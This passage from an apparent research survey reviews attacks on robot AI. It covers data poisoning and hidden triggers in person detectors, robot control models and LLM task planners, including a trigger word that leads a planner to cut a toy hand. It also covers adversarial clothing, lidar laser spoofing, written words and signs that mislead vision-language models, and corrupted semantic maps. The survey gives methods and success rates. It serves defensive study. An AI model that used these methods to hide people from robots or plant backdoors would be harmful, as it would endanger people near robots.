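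Real measurements look much the same. Ma and colleagues report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. For the class "person", poisoning lowered YOLOv3's score from 89.2 to 88.7 and raised YOLOv4's from 89.8 to 89.9. A buyer could not tell from these numbers which detector had the backdoor. Testing each class separately would have helped with Dahme's trucks, but it does not help here because the detectors still recognize people about as well as before. The test would have to include the trigger, which only the attacker knows. For this reason, Chan and colleagues also proposed Detector Cleanse, which checks for signs of a trigger while the detector is in use.

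### Attackers who cannot change the labels

Most of these attacks work only if someone can edit annotations. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) argue that this is implausible because companies that label their own data tightly control the process, and because labels from outside are reviewed for mismatches between image and annotation.

The objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on how the developer gets its data. Many developers pay outside workers to draw the boxes, and Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker is one of these workers and has no other access. Reviews also catch some changes more easily than others. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), an automatic checker found objects labelled with the wrong class more reliably than objects with no annotation. A review that would catch a person labelled "pallet" may therefore miss a person whose annotation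 was deleted.

Some attacks also survive a review of the labels. *TransCAB* (2022), a follow-up to the T-shirt experiments, relies on training software automatically shrinking large photographs. The attacker prepares an image that shows an ordinary, correctly labelled scene at full size but a different scene once the software has shrunk it. The reviewer sees the full-size image, but the detector learns from the shrunken one, in which a person in the trigger shirt has no box, or has the box and label of a dining table that is visible only at full size.

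The attack worked with 20 such images in a training set of 14,041. When the attacker chose the images carefully, YOLOv4 missed the wearer in 90% to 94% of real video frames on average, and Faster R-CNN labelled the wearer "diningtable" in about 93%. Two other detectors needed more poisoned images to learn the false label, and for one of them, CenterNet, the success rate stayed below 80% even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The attacker also has to know the size to which the software will shrink the images, though only a few sizes are in common use. The labels are correct only at full size, so a reviewer who looked at the shrunken images could see the mismatch.

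Parsons and Li's own attack targets lidar detectors and keeps all the training labels correct. The attacker adds an object with a distinctive shape to some of the cars in the training data. The detector learns to treat the shape as a sign of a car, and later classifies a pedestrian or cyclist carrying the object as a car. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, this worked in 73% of cases on PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector. So far Parsons and Li have only added the object's laser points to recorded scans, and they leave open whether a physical object would work. If it does, lidar classification would not be a safe fallback for a poisoned camera detector.

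### How much poison is enough

An experiment on language models by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute contradicts the idea that a larger training dataset is safer, which was suggested by attackers' usual practice of measuring their effort as a percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

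The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data.

The results for detectors vary much more.

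| Study | What the attacker controls | Poisoned images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCAB | Images, with labels that look correct | 20 | 0.14% |
| Ma and colleagues | Images and labels | 502 | about 3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Labels only | about 1,060 for a stable effect | 0.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | The whole training process | about 35,000 to 83,000 | 30% to 70% |

Only the number from Zhao and colleagues is roughly a minimum, because they lowered the rate until the attack became unstable. It is also unclear from these results whether the number of poisoned images matters or their share of the dataset, since both rise together when researchers vary the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), which also used patterns on clothing, reports success rates of 58% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 78% at 2%,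 85% at 5% and 90% at 50%. Most of the gain came from the first few per cent, but the curve would look the same if only the number of poisoned images mattered.

There are reasons to expect the language-model result to apply to detectors too. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples, and detectors learn through the same kind of steps. Detectors also usually train on each image many times. Ma and colleagues trained theirs for 100 rounds, using each poisoned image once per round.

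But a trigger phrase is identical every time, while a shirt looks different from each distance and angle, and the poisoned images have to cover that variety. In TransCAB, the success rate ranged from 59% to 94% depending on which 20 images were picked at random. The weaker set contained more people with their backs to the camera. A person in the trigger shirt also still has a head, arms and legs, like thousands of correctly labelled people in the same dataset. The gibberish backdoor had no such competing evidence to overcome. Adding more correctly labelled people may make the detector more likely to recognise the wearer as a person.

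A direct test would keep the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text. Until a detector has been tested this way, a robot maker should not assume that a larger training set will reduce the effect of the poisoned images.

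## Hidden triggers in robot control models and task planners

A poisoned person detector gives the wrong label, and the rest of the robot's software then acts on it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) handles both perception and action in one network, so an attacker can corrupt the movement directly without changing the labels. Since late 2024, researchers have done this in simulation and on real robot arms, and have planted similar backdoors in the language models that write robots' plans. They do not report a person within reach of the arm in any of these experiments.

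### Learning from recorded demonstrations

Most VLAs learn by imitation. An operator guides the robot through a task while software records it. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, describe such a recording as a series of time steps. Each step holds a camera image I, the text instruction T, the robot's state s (for an arm, the angles of its joints) and the operator's action a. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss

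L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(a | I, T, s)]

Here p_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the operator's action, and E is the average over all recorded steps. Once the robot is running, the model outputs an action, the arm moves, and the new image and joint angles go back into the model for the next step. For many arms, an action is seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. These numbers don't indicate what the gripper is holding or whether a person is in its way.

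The loss depends only on how well the model matches the recording, so if someone replaces the recorded actions, the model learns the replacements. A recording covers a whole task, so a false one shows the model how to reach for, grasp, lift and put down the wrong thing, with a matching camera image for every step. If the trigger is present throughout, the model can learn to complete the false sequence. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made recordings of this kind by adding an object to the scene and a phrase to the instruction, and replacing the actions with those of another task.

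Many hobbyists and laboratories share their recordings openly. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) describes a collection of 481 datasets from users of LeRobot, a free robotics library. It contains about 22,900 recordings and 10.6 million frames. Nothing guarantees that the contributors are honest, and a single false recording can give a model hundreds of false examples, since recordings average roughly 460 frames.

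### From disrupted tasks to chosen movements

*BadVLA* (2025) introduced the first backdoor made specifically for VLAs and tested it only in simulation. The attacker is a company that trains the model for a customer, so it controls the training program as well as the data. The first stage of training changes only the perception module, keeping its output for normal images close to the original and pushing its output for images with the trigger as far away as possible. The second stage freezes this module and trains the rest of the model on clean recordings, so the rest never learns to handle the shifted output. When the trigger appears, the arm moves erratically.

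The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The attacked version of OpenVLA, a widely used open model, completed 93% to 100% of tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The tests counted an attack as successful whenever the robot failed its task. The arm drifts off course and misses the object, and the attacker does not control where it goes.

Li and colleagues wanted to choose the robot's movements, so they counted an attack as successful only if the robot carried out the attacker's whole sequence, such as picking up a particular object and putting it somewhere else. With 4% of the recordings poisoned, attacks succeeded in an average of 58.4% of simulated trials across three models. The success rate reached 100% for one model on one set of tasks, but averaged only 28% on the set with the longest and most varied tasks.

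This result also corrects an impression left by *BadVLA*, in which ordinary data poisoning made the model fail every task even without the trigger. That poisoning paired the trigger with random actions, which give the model nothing consistent to learn. When Guo and colleagues replaced random movements in their poisoned recordings with consistently wrong ones, attack success on five tasks with a real arm rose from 68–76% to 89–92%.

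Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, cut the share of poisoned recordings to 1%. Their trigger is an object that the attacker wants the robot to pick up and put on a plate, regardless of its instructions. They first adjusted the object's appearance, size and position using a copy of the model. They then trained separate sets of weights on the clean and poisoned recordings, so that the many clean recordings would not outweigh the few poisoned ones, and merged the two sets afterwards.

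The simulated robot, running an improved version of OpenVLA on one LIBERO task set, completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of 500 triggered trials. It completed 95.2% of its normal tasks without the trigger. The attack succeeded in an average of 78.2% of trials across four models and four task sets, while the best earlier method succeeded in 15.5% at the same poisoning rate.

The 1% figure understates the difficulty of the attack, because the attacker also needs the model's weights and control of the training. Most of the gain came from the object's design, though. Success fell from 86.4% to 20.4% with an unadjusted object, but only to 68.8% with the adjusted object and a single set of weights for all the recordings. An attacker who could only contribute recordings might therefore achieve much of the effect if they could design the object using a public copy of the model.

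Huang and colleagues also show that controlling a robot is much harder than disrupting it. In one simulated test, an earlier method made the robot fail its own task in 94.2% of trials but complete the attacker's in only 35.6%. The earlier methods nearly always brought the arm to the trigger object, but the arm then often failed to carry the object or put it down properly. This difference may matter less to someone standing beside the robot, because an arm that has gone off course could also hit them, and none of these measures would record the collision.

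### Starting positions and trigger words

Changes in light and viewing angle can weaken visual triggers, as they did with some person detectors. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the arm's starting position as the trigger. They assume an attacker who can alter the training recordings but knows nothing about the model trained on them. The attacker, for example a maintenance technician, later activates the trigger by leaving the arm in a slightly unusual pose.

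They tested this on a real SO-101, an inexpensive arm that hobbyists can print and assemble, with five models and five tasks such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They poisoned 10% of the 100 recordings for each task. When the arm started from the trigger position, it failed its task in about 90% to 98% of trials, depending on the model and task. The visual trigger from *BadVLA* caused failure in 54% to 76% of trials on the same arm. The two methods did about equally well in simulation, which fits the explanation that real light and camera angles weaken visual triggers.

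Bühler and Schutera used a word in the instruction as the trigger. They trained smolVLA, a small open model, to make a real SO-101 robot arm put a Lego brick on a black square. They added zero, one or three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones. In each poisoned recording, the instruction contained the trigger word and every action was the same fixed joint position. With three poisoned recordings, the robot failed all 90 trials in which the word appeared, and the arm held a fixed position instead of reaching for the brick. Without the word, the robot succeeded about half the time, as it did with no poisoning.

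A single poisoned recording cut the success rate with the trigger word to 6.7%, although the arm still moved plausibly. The fair comparison is with 27.8%, not 50%, because the unfamiliar word also lowered the success rate of the model trained without poisoned recordings.

Three recordings were about 1% of this dataset. The same share of the LeRobot collection would be about 230 recordings, which one person could produce by editing existing ones. Far fewer might be enough if the number of false examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for text. Bühler and Schutera tested only one task, one model and one trigger word, so their results don't settle this.

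A robot that stops working could still be dangerous. This arm learned to go to its fixed position regardless of the camera image, so it might well do so with someone's hand in the way, though nobody has tested that.

### Backdoors that outlast fine-tuning

Companies that use a VLA usually download a base model and fine-tune it on their own recordings. Chan and colleagues found that fine-tuning poisoned object detectors on clean data removed most of the misclassification backdoors. *BadVLA*, however, reports that attack success still averaged more than 90% after fine-tuning on other simulated tasks.

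Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found the opposite. After clean fine-tuning, BadVLA succeeded in only 31.7% of cases on LIBERO and 36.6% on a real arm. They object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. The attack may also weaken because it teaches no particular wrong movement. It relies on the rest of the model mishandling an unfamiliar input, and further training can change how the model handles that input.

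Zhou and colleagues then built a backdoor that better survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those closest to the movement output. When they planted the backdoor only in the stable parts, attack success on LIBERO was 95.3% after the user's fine-tuning. It was 42.2% when they spread the backdoor over the whole model, and 10.8% when they put it only in the parts that change most.

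On a real arm with three tabletop tasks, the backdoor scored 79.8% after fine-tuning. This score, which BadVLA also uses, compares the attacked model with a clean one:

ASR = min(1, (1 − S_t / C_t) × (S_n / C_n))

S is the attacked model's task success rate, and C is the clean model's. The letters t and n mark results with and without the trigger. The clean robot completed only about 29% of the real tasks, and the attacked robot completed about 5% when the trigger was present. The score of 79.8% therefore represents a drop of about 24 percentage points from an already low success rate.

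Huang and colleagues' backdoor also survived further training on clean data in simulation. After 5,000 steps, the attacker's task still succeeded in 73.4% of trials, down from 86.4%. Normal performance also fell by five points, so part of the decline probably reflects a worse model rather than a weaker backdoor. A company therefore cannot assume that training on its own clean recordings will remove a backdoor that the supplier put in the base model.

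### From simulation to real arms

The table compares simulated and physical results. If a study used several models, the simulated figure is either a range or the result for the model closest to the one on the real arm.

| Attack | What counts as success | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, repeated by Guo and colleagues | Robot fails its task | 46–89% | 54–76% |
| Starting position, Guo and colleagues | Robot fails its task | 43–90% | 90–98% |
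| Trigger word, Bühler and Schutera | Robot fails its task | Not tested | 100% |
| Backdoor in stable parts, Zhou and colleagues | Robot fails its task, relative to a clean model | 95% | 80% |
| Opening the gripper, repeated by Li and colleagues | Arm stays still | 94% | 20% |
| Chosen sequence, Li and colleagues | Robot completes the attacker's task | 48% | 50% |
| Chosen sequence, Huang and colleagues | Robot completes the attacker's task | 80% | 57.5% |

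An attack's success in simulation is a poor guide to its success on a real arm. The effect of the attack that opens the gripper almost disappeared outside the simulator, while the effect of the one triggered by the starting position grew stronger. Real robots also fail more often without any attack, which inflates the measured attack success rate when every task failure counts as a successful attack. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, about half of the trials failed even without the trigger word.

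The two attacks with a chosen sequence avoid this problem, because a clumsy robot is unlikely to carry out the attacker's task by accident. Huang and colleagues added two poisoned recordings to 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. In 80 trials with the trigger, the arm completed the attacker's task 46 times and failed its assigned task 72 times. Without the trigger, it completed 48 of 80 normal tasks, compared with 50 for a clean model, so an owner would hardly have noticed a difference.

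### A plan that ends with the wrong cut

A task planner can also contain a backdoor. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, first posted under the name Robo-Troj, on a common arrangement in which a robot sends requests to a large language model on a central server. The developer cannot change that model but can train a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed before each request to steer the model towards a type of task, such as kitchen work.

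The attacker plants the backdoor in the soft prompt, either by supplying its training data or by accessing the training itself, but cannot alter the server's model or the robot's hardware. The attacker must later get a trigger word into a request, which causes the server's model to write a harmful plan.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven open language models with two trigger words each, poisoning 10% of the training data with each word. Attack success was between 97.3% and 100%. It was measured as the average share of the attacker's three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut the hand) that appeared in the plan, so a plan with both knife steps but no cut still scored two thirds. A score of 97.3% still means that at least 92% of the plans included the cut. Without a trigger word, the plans contained almost none of the harmful steps. These figures describe written plans, not movements.

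They also ran the attack on a physical robot, an arm on a wheeled base, with a toy apple, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table. The robot's task was to serve the apple. According to Popular Science, the normal plan ends with the robot cutting the apple. The plan with the trigger word differed only in the last step. The robot put the apple on the cutting board and picked up the knife, then "cut" the hand. The researchers' web page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, has videos of one harmful and one normal run on the real robot. The videos show that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would succeed.

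In a separate test, two trigger words in the same soft prompt each produced a different harmful plan, with 99.1% success. One plan was to put a cat on a stove and turn the stove on. A badly made backdoor can also activate by accident. When the researchers chose ten trigger words by hand, unrelated words in the same position produced the harmful plan in as many as 71.6% of cases. When an optimisation program chose the words, the figure was 2.5%.

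The study covers household tasks and open models with up to eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The attacker also needs a way to add a word to the user's request. Because a plan is text, a defender can have another program check it before the robot moves. The same research group has built such a checker, PROTEA.

### A changed category and a changed action

In MuTRAP, the plan correctly labels the toy hand as a hand and includes a step to cut it. A category flip would have made the robot treat the hand as something else. If the robot finds objects by name, accurate recognition helps the attacker, because the robot might not find a hand to cut if its detector labelled the toy hand "apple".

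In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attacked real robot arms that use separate software for planning, perception and movement. They inserted an extra vision-language model that interferes with perception by swapping the objects in the task when a trigger object is in view. Told to move a triangular board to "the human", the arm moved the human to the board. (It was a small desktop arm, so the human must have been a figure.) The robot still followed the rule "pick up this and take it to that", but it treated the person as the thing to be carried, which is close to a category flip.

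With VLAs it is harder to tell whether an attack has damaged recognition or only the robot's actions, because the network may never output a label. Huang and colleagues' robot arm must have located both the trigger cup and the plate to put one on the other, so at least that much recognition still worked. In *BadVLA*, however, the trigger greatly changed the perception module's output. The similarity between its outputs for scenes with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction, so that attack may well damage recognition too. None of these studies examined whether an attacked model still represents someone as a person, but researchers could check this by fitting simple classifiers to the model's internal activations, as others have done with VLAs.

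The toy hand shows that tampering can endanger people without making a robot mistake them for objects. Harmful plans and misclassification call for different checks. Testing the robot's person detector would not reveal an attack like MuTRAP, even if the tester knew the trigger word, because the attack leaves the detector unchanged. A rule against cutting anything labelled "hand" would block the harmful plan, unless someone had also changed the label.

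The difference also matters after an accident. In Tempe, investigators could read from the log how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian. If a robot with a separate detector and planner cuts someone's hand, a log that labels it "hand" would suggest a fault in the planner, while the label "apple" would suggest a fault in the detector. A VLA that goes straight from image to movement may leave no such record.

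## False inputs that change what a working robot perceives

An evasion attack changes only what reaches the robot's sensors and leaves the model intact, unlike poisoned data and backdoors. The attacker can be a passer-by in a printed shirt, someone at the roadside with a laser, or someone who puts up a sign.

### Searching for an input that causes an error

Where training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss L, an evasion attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it:

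maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f_θ is the model, x the original image, y its correct annotation, δ the attacker's change and ε the limit on the size of that change. In the purely digital version, ε limits the change to each pixel's value, commonly to 4/255, or four of its 255 brightness steps, which a person would hardly notice.

A passer-by can't adjust every pixel in a robot's camera image, so physical attacks change only a limited area of it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same blending formula as *BadDet*, with the pattern's strength α set to 1 where the attacker's sign appears and 0 elsewhere. The colours inside that area can change freely, which is why many adversarial patterns are easy for people to notice.

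To hide a person, the attacker searches for a pattern that lowers the highest "person" score of any box in the image. To make the detector relabel a person, the attacker would raise the score of the chosen object class. In both cases the search program tries the pattern under many random rotations, positions and brightness levels and optimises the average score, because a pattern tuned to one view would fail as soon as the wearer moved.

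### Clothing that hides its wearer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, optimised a pattern on a computer model of a human body, seen from different angles against photographed backgrounds. They printed it on fabric, made a shirt and trousers, and filmed two people wearing them while turning in circles. Faster R-CNN failed to find the wearer in 96% of frames.

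A frame counted as a success if the detector returned no sufficiently confident "person" box in the right place. That would include frames in which it labelled the wearer as an object, so the 96% figure doesn't separate people the detector missed from people it mistook for objects.

The same clothes also worked against nine defended versions of the detector, in 65% to 98% of frames. The best defence was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the detector on altered images. It cut the success rate to 5% for clothes designed against only the undefended detector, but the rate rose to 65% when Zhang and colleagues included that defence in their search. The success rate a robot maker should expect therefore depends on whether the attacker can obtain a similar defended model.

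Most defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the clothes' pattern was visible. From the front, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. Its success rate against most defences fell with distance but stayed above 20% throughout.

Such clothing has improved quickly. Ma and colleagues list success rates of 17% to 64% for early patches and T-shirts, measured on an older detector. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports rates above 90% at most angles around the body, while the rate for an earlier camouflage design varied widely with the angle. A pattern may still fail on a detector it wasn't made for. *VFACamou* (2026) compared four earlier methods on eight detectors, and one method succeeded 62% of the time on one detector but only 5% on another.

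Clothing can also hide people from a heat-sensing camera, an obvious second check because it ignores printed colours. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing that alters the wearer's heat image. At 1 to 12 metres, it hid people from a thermal detector in 80% of images indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 7% to 8% for ordinary clothes. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that, in tests with five volunteers, evaded several detectors that combine visible-light and thermal cameras. None of this clothing changes the shape of the body, so a laser scanner should still detect that something is there.

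### Interference with cameras and laser scanners

An attacker can also disturb the sensor itself. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, describes sound waves that disrupt the motion sensor that a camera's image stabiliser relies on, blurring the picture until detection fails. In one attack, a printed patch had no effect until the sound was added. The sound source has to be close to the sensor and well aligned with it, which makes the method hard to use on a moving robot.

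Lasers can remove a person from lidar data. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) did this in *You Can't See Me* by exploiting two ordinary features of spinning lidars. When several reflections arrive from the same direction, the scanner by default keeps the strongest. The scanner and the software that processes its data also discard points that seem very close, because these are often reflections from the vehicle itself. The attacker's pulses imitate a strong reflection from very close by. The scanner keeps the false point instead of the real one, and the filter then deletes the false point, leaving no points where the person stands.

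Cao and colleagues first simulated this on real street recordings of 100 pedestrians, using three systems that combine camera and lidar. Without the attack, the systems detected 63% to 80% of the pedestrians. When the attack blanked out four degrees of the lidar's view, each detected 4%.

The cameras still had a clear view of those pedestrians. One of the systems, from Autoware, confirmed an obstacle only if the camera and lidar detections overlapped by at least half, so losing the lidar points was enough to make it miss the person. A second sensor helps only if the robot reacts when either sensor detects someone, because an attacker needs to fool just one sensor when both have to agree.

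They then tried the attack on a real person who walked across the road 4 metres in front of a stationary car. All the person's lidar points disappeared while the person was in the attacked area. In another test, a small robot drove towards a pedestrian at 0.1 metres per second, and the attack removed at least 90% of the pedestrian's points 96% of the time. For safety, they used a traffic cone instead of a person when the car was moving at about 5 km/h. Collisions with pedestrians happened only in a driving simulator, where they assumed that the laser removed every point in the attacked area.

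Many newer lidars defeat this method by varying the timing of their pulses or marking them so that they can recognise their own. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, used rapid pulses that need no exact timing, and a tracking system that could aim at a lidar 110 metres away. Against a car travelling at 60 km/h, the removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. A variant designed for lidars that mark their pulses succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away.

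The hidden object was a mock car, which is larger than a person and so gives the laser a wider area to cover. In a separate test, a vehicle running Autoware's software failed to detect the mock car and hit it. That removal test ran at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, according to the project page of Sato and colleagues.

### How a written word competes with appearance

Models that connect images with language have a weakness that attackers can exploit without a laser or an optimised pattern. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, explain it with CLIP, a model that many robots use to name what they see. CLIP uses one network for images and another for text to turn each input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training on 400 million captioned pictures moved the vectors of each image and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart, so both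 kinds of vector lie in the same space.

To name an object, the software compares the image vector u with the text vector v of each candidate label, such as "a photo of a cup", and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This score is higher when the two vectors point in closer directions. Writing in the picture also affects u. The image network learned from photographs full of packaging, signs and book covers, so it partly represents a visible word by its meaning. That moves u towards the label for the word, though everything else in the picture affects u too.

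In an invented example, a picture of a worker scores 0.26 for "person" and 0.20 for "box". When the worker carries a sheet with the word "box" on it, the scores become 0.24 and 0.27, so "box" now scores highest even though the worker's face, arms and legs are all still visible. Robots often crop the image around each detected object before naming it, so any word in that area takes up more of the cropped image.

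*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how much nearby writing reduces a model's accuracy at identifying objects. It used 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than when the writing was covered. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%. Larger notes reduced accuracy more.

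Allowing only two answers probably exaggerates the danger, because the false word was always one of them. A robot whose list of labels doesn't include that word might not be affected.

Models that add a large language model to the image network varied widely in how many points they lost. Three versions of LLaVA, an open model, used the same image network, but the version with 7 billion parameters lost 39 points and the one with 34 billion lost 14. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8 and GPT-4o lost 3. A stronger language model can apparently make up for much of the image network's weakness.

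One of the words on the notes was "pedestrian", which tests whether a model would mistake an object for a person. None of the photographs tested the reverse error, mistaking a person for an object.

Iranmanesh and Liu tested the effect on a complete household robot in simulation. Stickers in the room carried the name of the object the robot was supposed to fetch. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 usable trials (67.8%), and in some of these the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. Iranmanesh and Liu had replaced part of the robot's perception with CLIP for the test because its original detector wasn't sensitive to writing. The study covered only objects, not people.

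### Signs that a robot obeys

A sign can also make a robot do something harmful even when the robot's labels are correct. Burbano and colleagues put printed instructions in view of robots controlled by vision-language models. The attacker knows roughly what the robot has been told to do and can query the same model, but has no access to its weights. A program searches for wording and colours that work across many views.

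In the physical test, another robot car blocked a small robot car's way, and the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o issued the command to proceed in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other car and 93% when it stood to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL, an open model, did so in 54% and 42% of cases, compared with 17% without a sign. These percentages count the models' commands for photographs from the car's camera, and no people were present.

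GPT-4o's explanations show that it recognised the obstacle and even mentioned a possible collision, but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. Yet it lost only 3 points in SCAM. A model that reads well can distinguish a word from the object beside it and still follow a written instruction, so a good score on naming objects is weak evidence that a model will resist this attack.

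Burbano and colleagues also digitally added signs to street photographs they had not used in the search. GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in 82% of cases, compared with 2% without a sign. For InternVL, the rate rose only from 33% to 51%. In one scene, GPT-4o identified pedestrians on a crossing but still changed its command from braking to turning left.

### From single images to a moving robot

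The strongest evidence about people comes from clothing and lidar. The tests with written words mostly used objects.

| Study | False input | What it affected | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Printed clothes | Two people | Real video | Missed in 96% of frames |
| Cao and colleagues | Laser pulses | 100 recorded pedestrians | Simulated attack on real recordings | Detection fell from 63–80% to 4% |
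| Cao and colleagues | Laser pulses | One pedestrian | Real robot at 0.1 m/s | At least 90% of points removed, 96% of the time |
| Sato and colleagues | Laser pulses | Mock car | Real car at 60 km/h | At least 96% success until 20 m |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Handwritten words | Everyday objects | Photographs | Accuracy fell by 26 points on average |
| Iranmanesh and Liu | Printed words | Household objects | Simulation | 68% success |
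| Burbano and colleagues | Printed instructions | Another robot car | Real camera images | 42–93% success |

Researchers have tested most attacks in the wider literature on only one type of sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on detection or localisation and found only four that had been tested on systems combining several types.

Tracking over time also makes the attack harder. A tracker can keep following a person through a few missed frames, so hiding someone requires a long run of misses. If each frame were independent, clothes that hide the wearer in 96% of frames would do so for 30 frames in a row, about a second of video, 29% of the time. For clothes that work in 65% of frames, the chance would be about two in a million.

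Real frames are not independent, because misses cluster at certain angles. Against the undefended detector, Zhang and colleagues' clothes worked in 99% of frames when the wearer walked straight towards the camera or straight away from it. If frames at those angles were independent of each other, the chance of 30 misses in a row would be about 74%. The pattern therefore works best when a person is walking directly towards a robot, which is also when they are in the most danger. Zhang and colleagues scored each frame separately, so their results don't show how well a tracker would have followed someone wearing the clothes.

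The robot's speed determines how long the attack has to last. A vehicle moving at speed v that can brake at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so if it detects a person only within that distance, it can't stop in time. For a car at 60 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s², this distance is about 20 metres. For a warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², it is about 0.6 metres, so the attacker would have to keep the person hidden almost until contact. But a wrong label saved in the robot's map can remain after the false input has gone.

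## Corrupted maps, memories and knowledge bases

A robot whose detector, planner and sensors all work properly can still treat a person as an object if a record it consults is wrong. The record may be in the robot's semantic map, its notes on earlier tasks or its knowledge base. Researchers have studied these records much less than cameras and models. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers 58 attacks on robots and similar systems. Of these, 29 involve perception, but only four directly involve the stored state of the world and two the system's memory or the documents it looks up.

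### Why a stored label outlives the observation

*Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a typical way to build a semantic map. The robot first uses lidar or a depth camera to map free and occupied floor as a grid. A vision-language model names the objects in the camera image, and the range sensor supplies their positions. Each detection becomes an entry on the map. If a new detection is close to an existing entry, the software merges them by averaging their positions, keeping the higher confidence score and adding to the record of observations.

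The merging rule affects how long an error lasts. Suppose the software keeps the label with the highest score. If the detector labels a seated worker "box" once with a score of 0.90, then "person" ten times with a score of 0.80, the map will still contain a box. A majority vote would correct the entry after the second "person" label.

A planner later reads the entry instead of the original image. In *SG-CoT* (2026), a language model queries the map with two functions, one that returns objects with a given name or attribute and one that returns relations such as "on top of". The model checks its reasoning against the answers, which helps stop it from inventing objects. The same check would lead it to accept a false entry. Earlier mapping systems treat the map as trustworthy once it is built, according to *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026).

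A robot sent to fetch a cup from another room has to remember where it saw one, so it needs to store some labels. But a stored label stays in use until the robot looks at the same place again and the merging rule replaces it with a new one. Liu, Guo and colleagues also point out that a planner can follow the user's request and still do the wrong thing if the stored facts are false. A filter that looks for malicious commands may miss a false entry such as "box, by the window", because it contains no command.

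### Stickers in the map of a household robot

Iranmanesh and Liu, whose sticker attack on a simulated household robot is described above, traced the error from the camera through the map to the gripper. The robot had to find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and put it down in a given place. A detector outlined each item and measured its position, and CLIP compared the outlined part of the image with the name of the requested object. If the similarity score exceeded 0.28, the software labelled the item as the requested object and recorded the label in a three-dimensional grid of 5 cm cells.

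In the inspected scenes without stickers, requested objects scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker with the requested object's name scored about as high as the object itself, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the sticker would also have excluded the object.

Without any attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 episodes, each a combination of a home, an object and a starting position. In 860 it never found the object, and in 49 it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu therefore tested the attack only on the 59 episodes in which the robot had reached the last step, so that they could attribute a wrong pick to the sticker. These are the 5% of episodes in which the robot did best, so the results may not hold for the rest.

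In each episode, the researchers put one sticker on a surface along the robot's expected route, closer to its starting point than the real object. In the 40 of 59 attacks that succeeded (67.8%), the robot picked up the wrong thing, and in seven of those it also delivered it. In the other 33, it carried the wrong thing to the destination but failed to put it down, just as it had failed to put down the right object before the attack.

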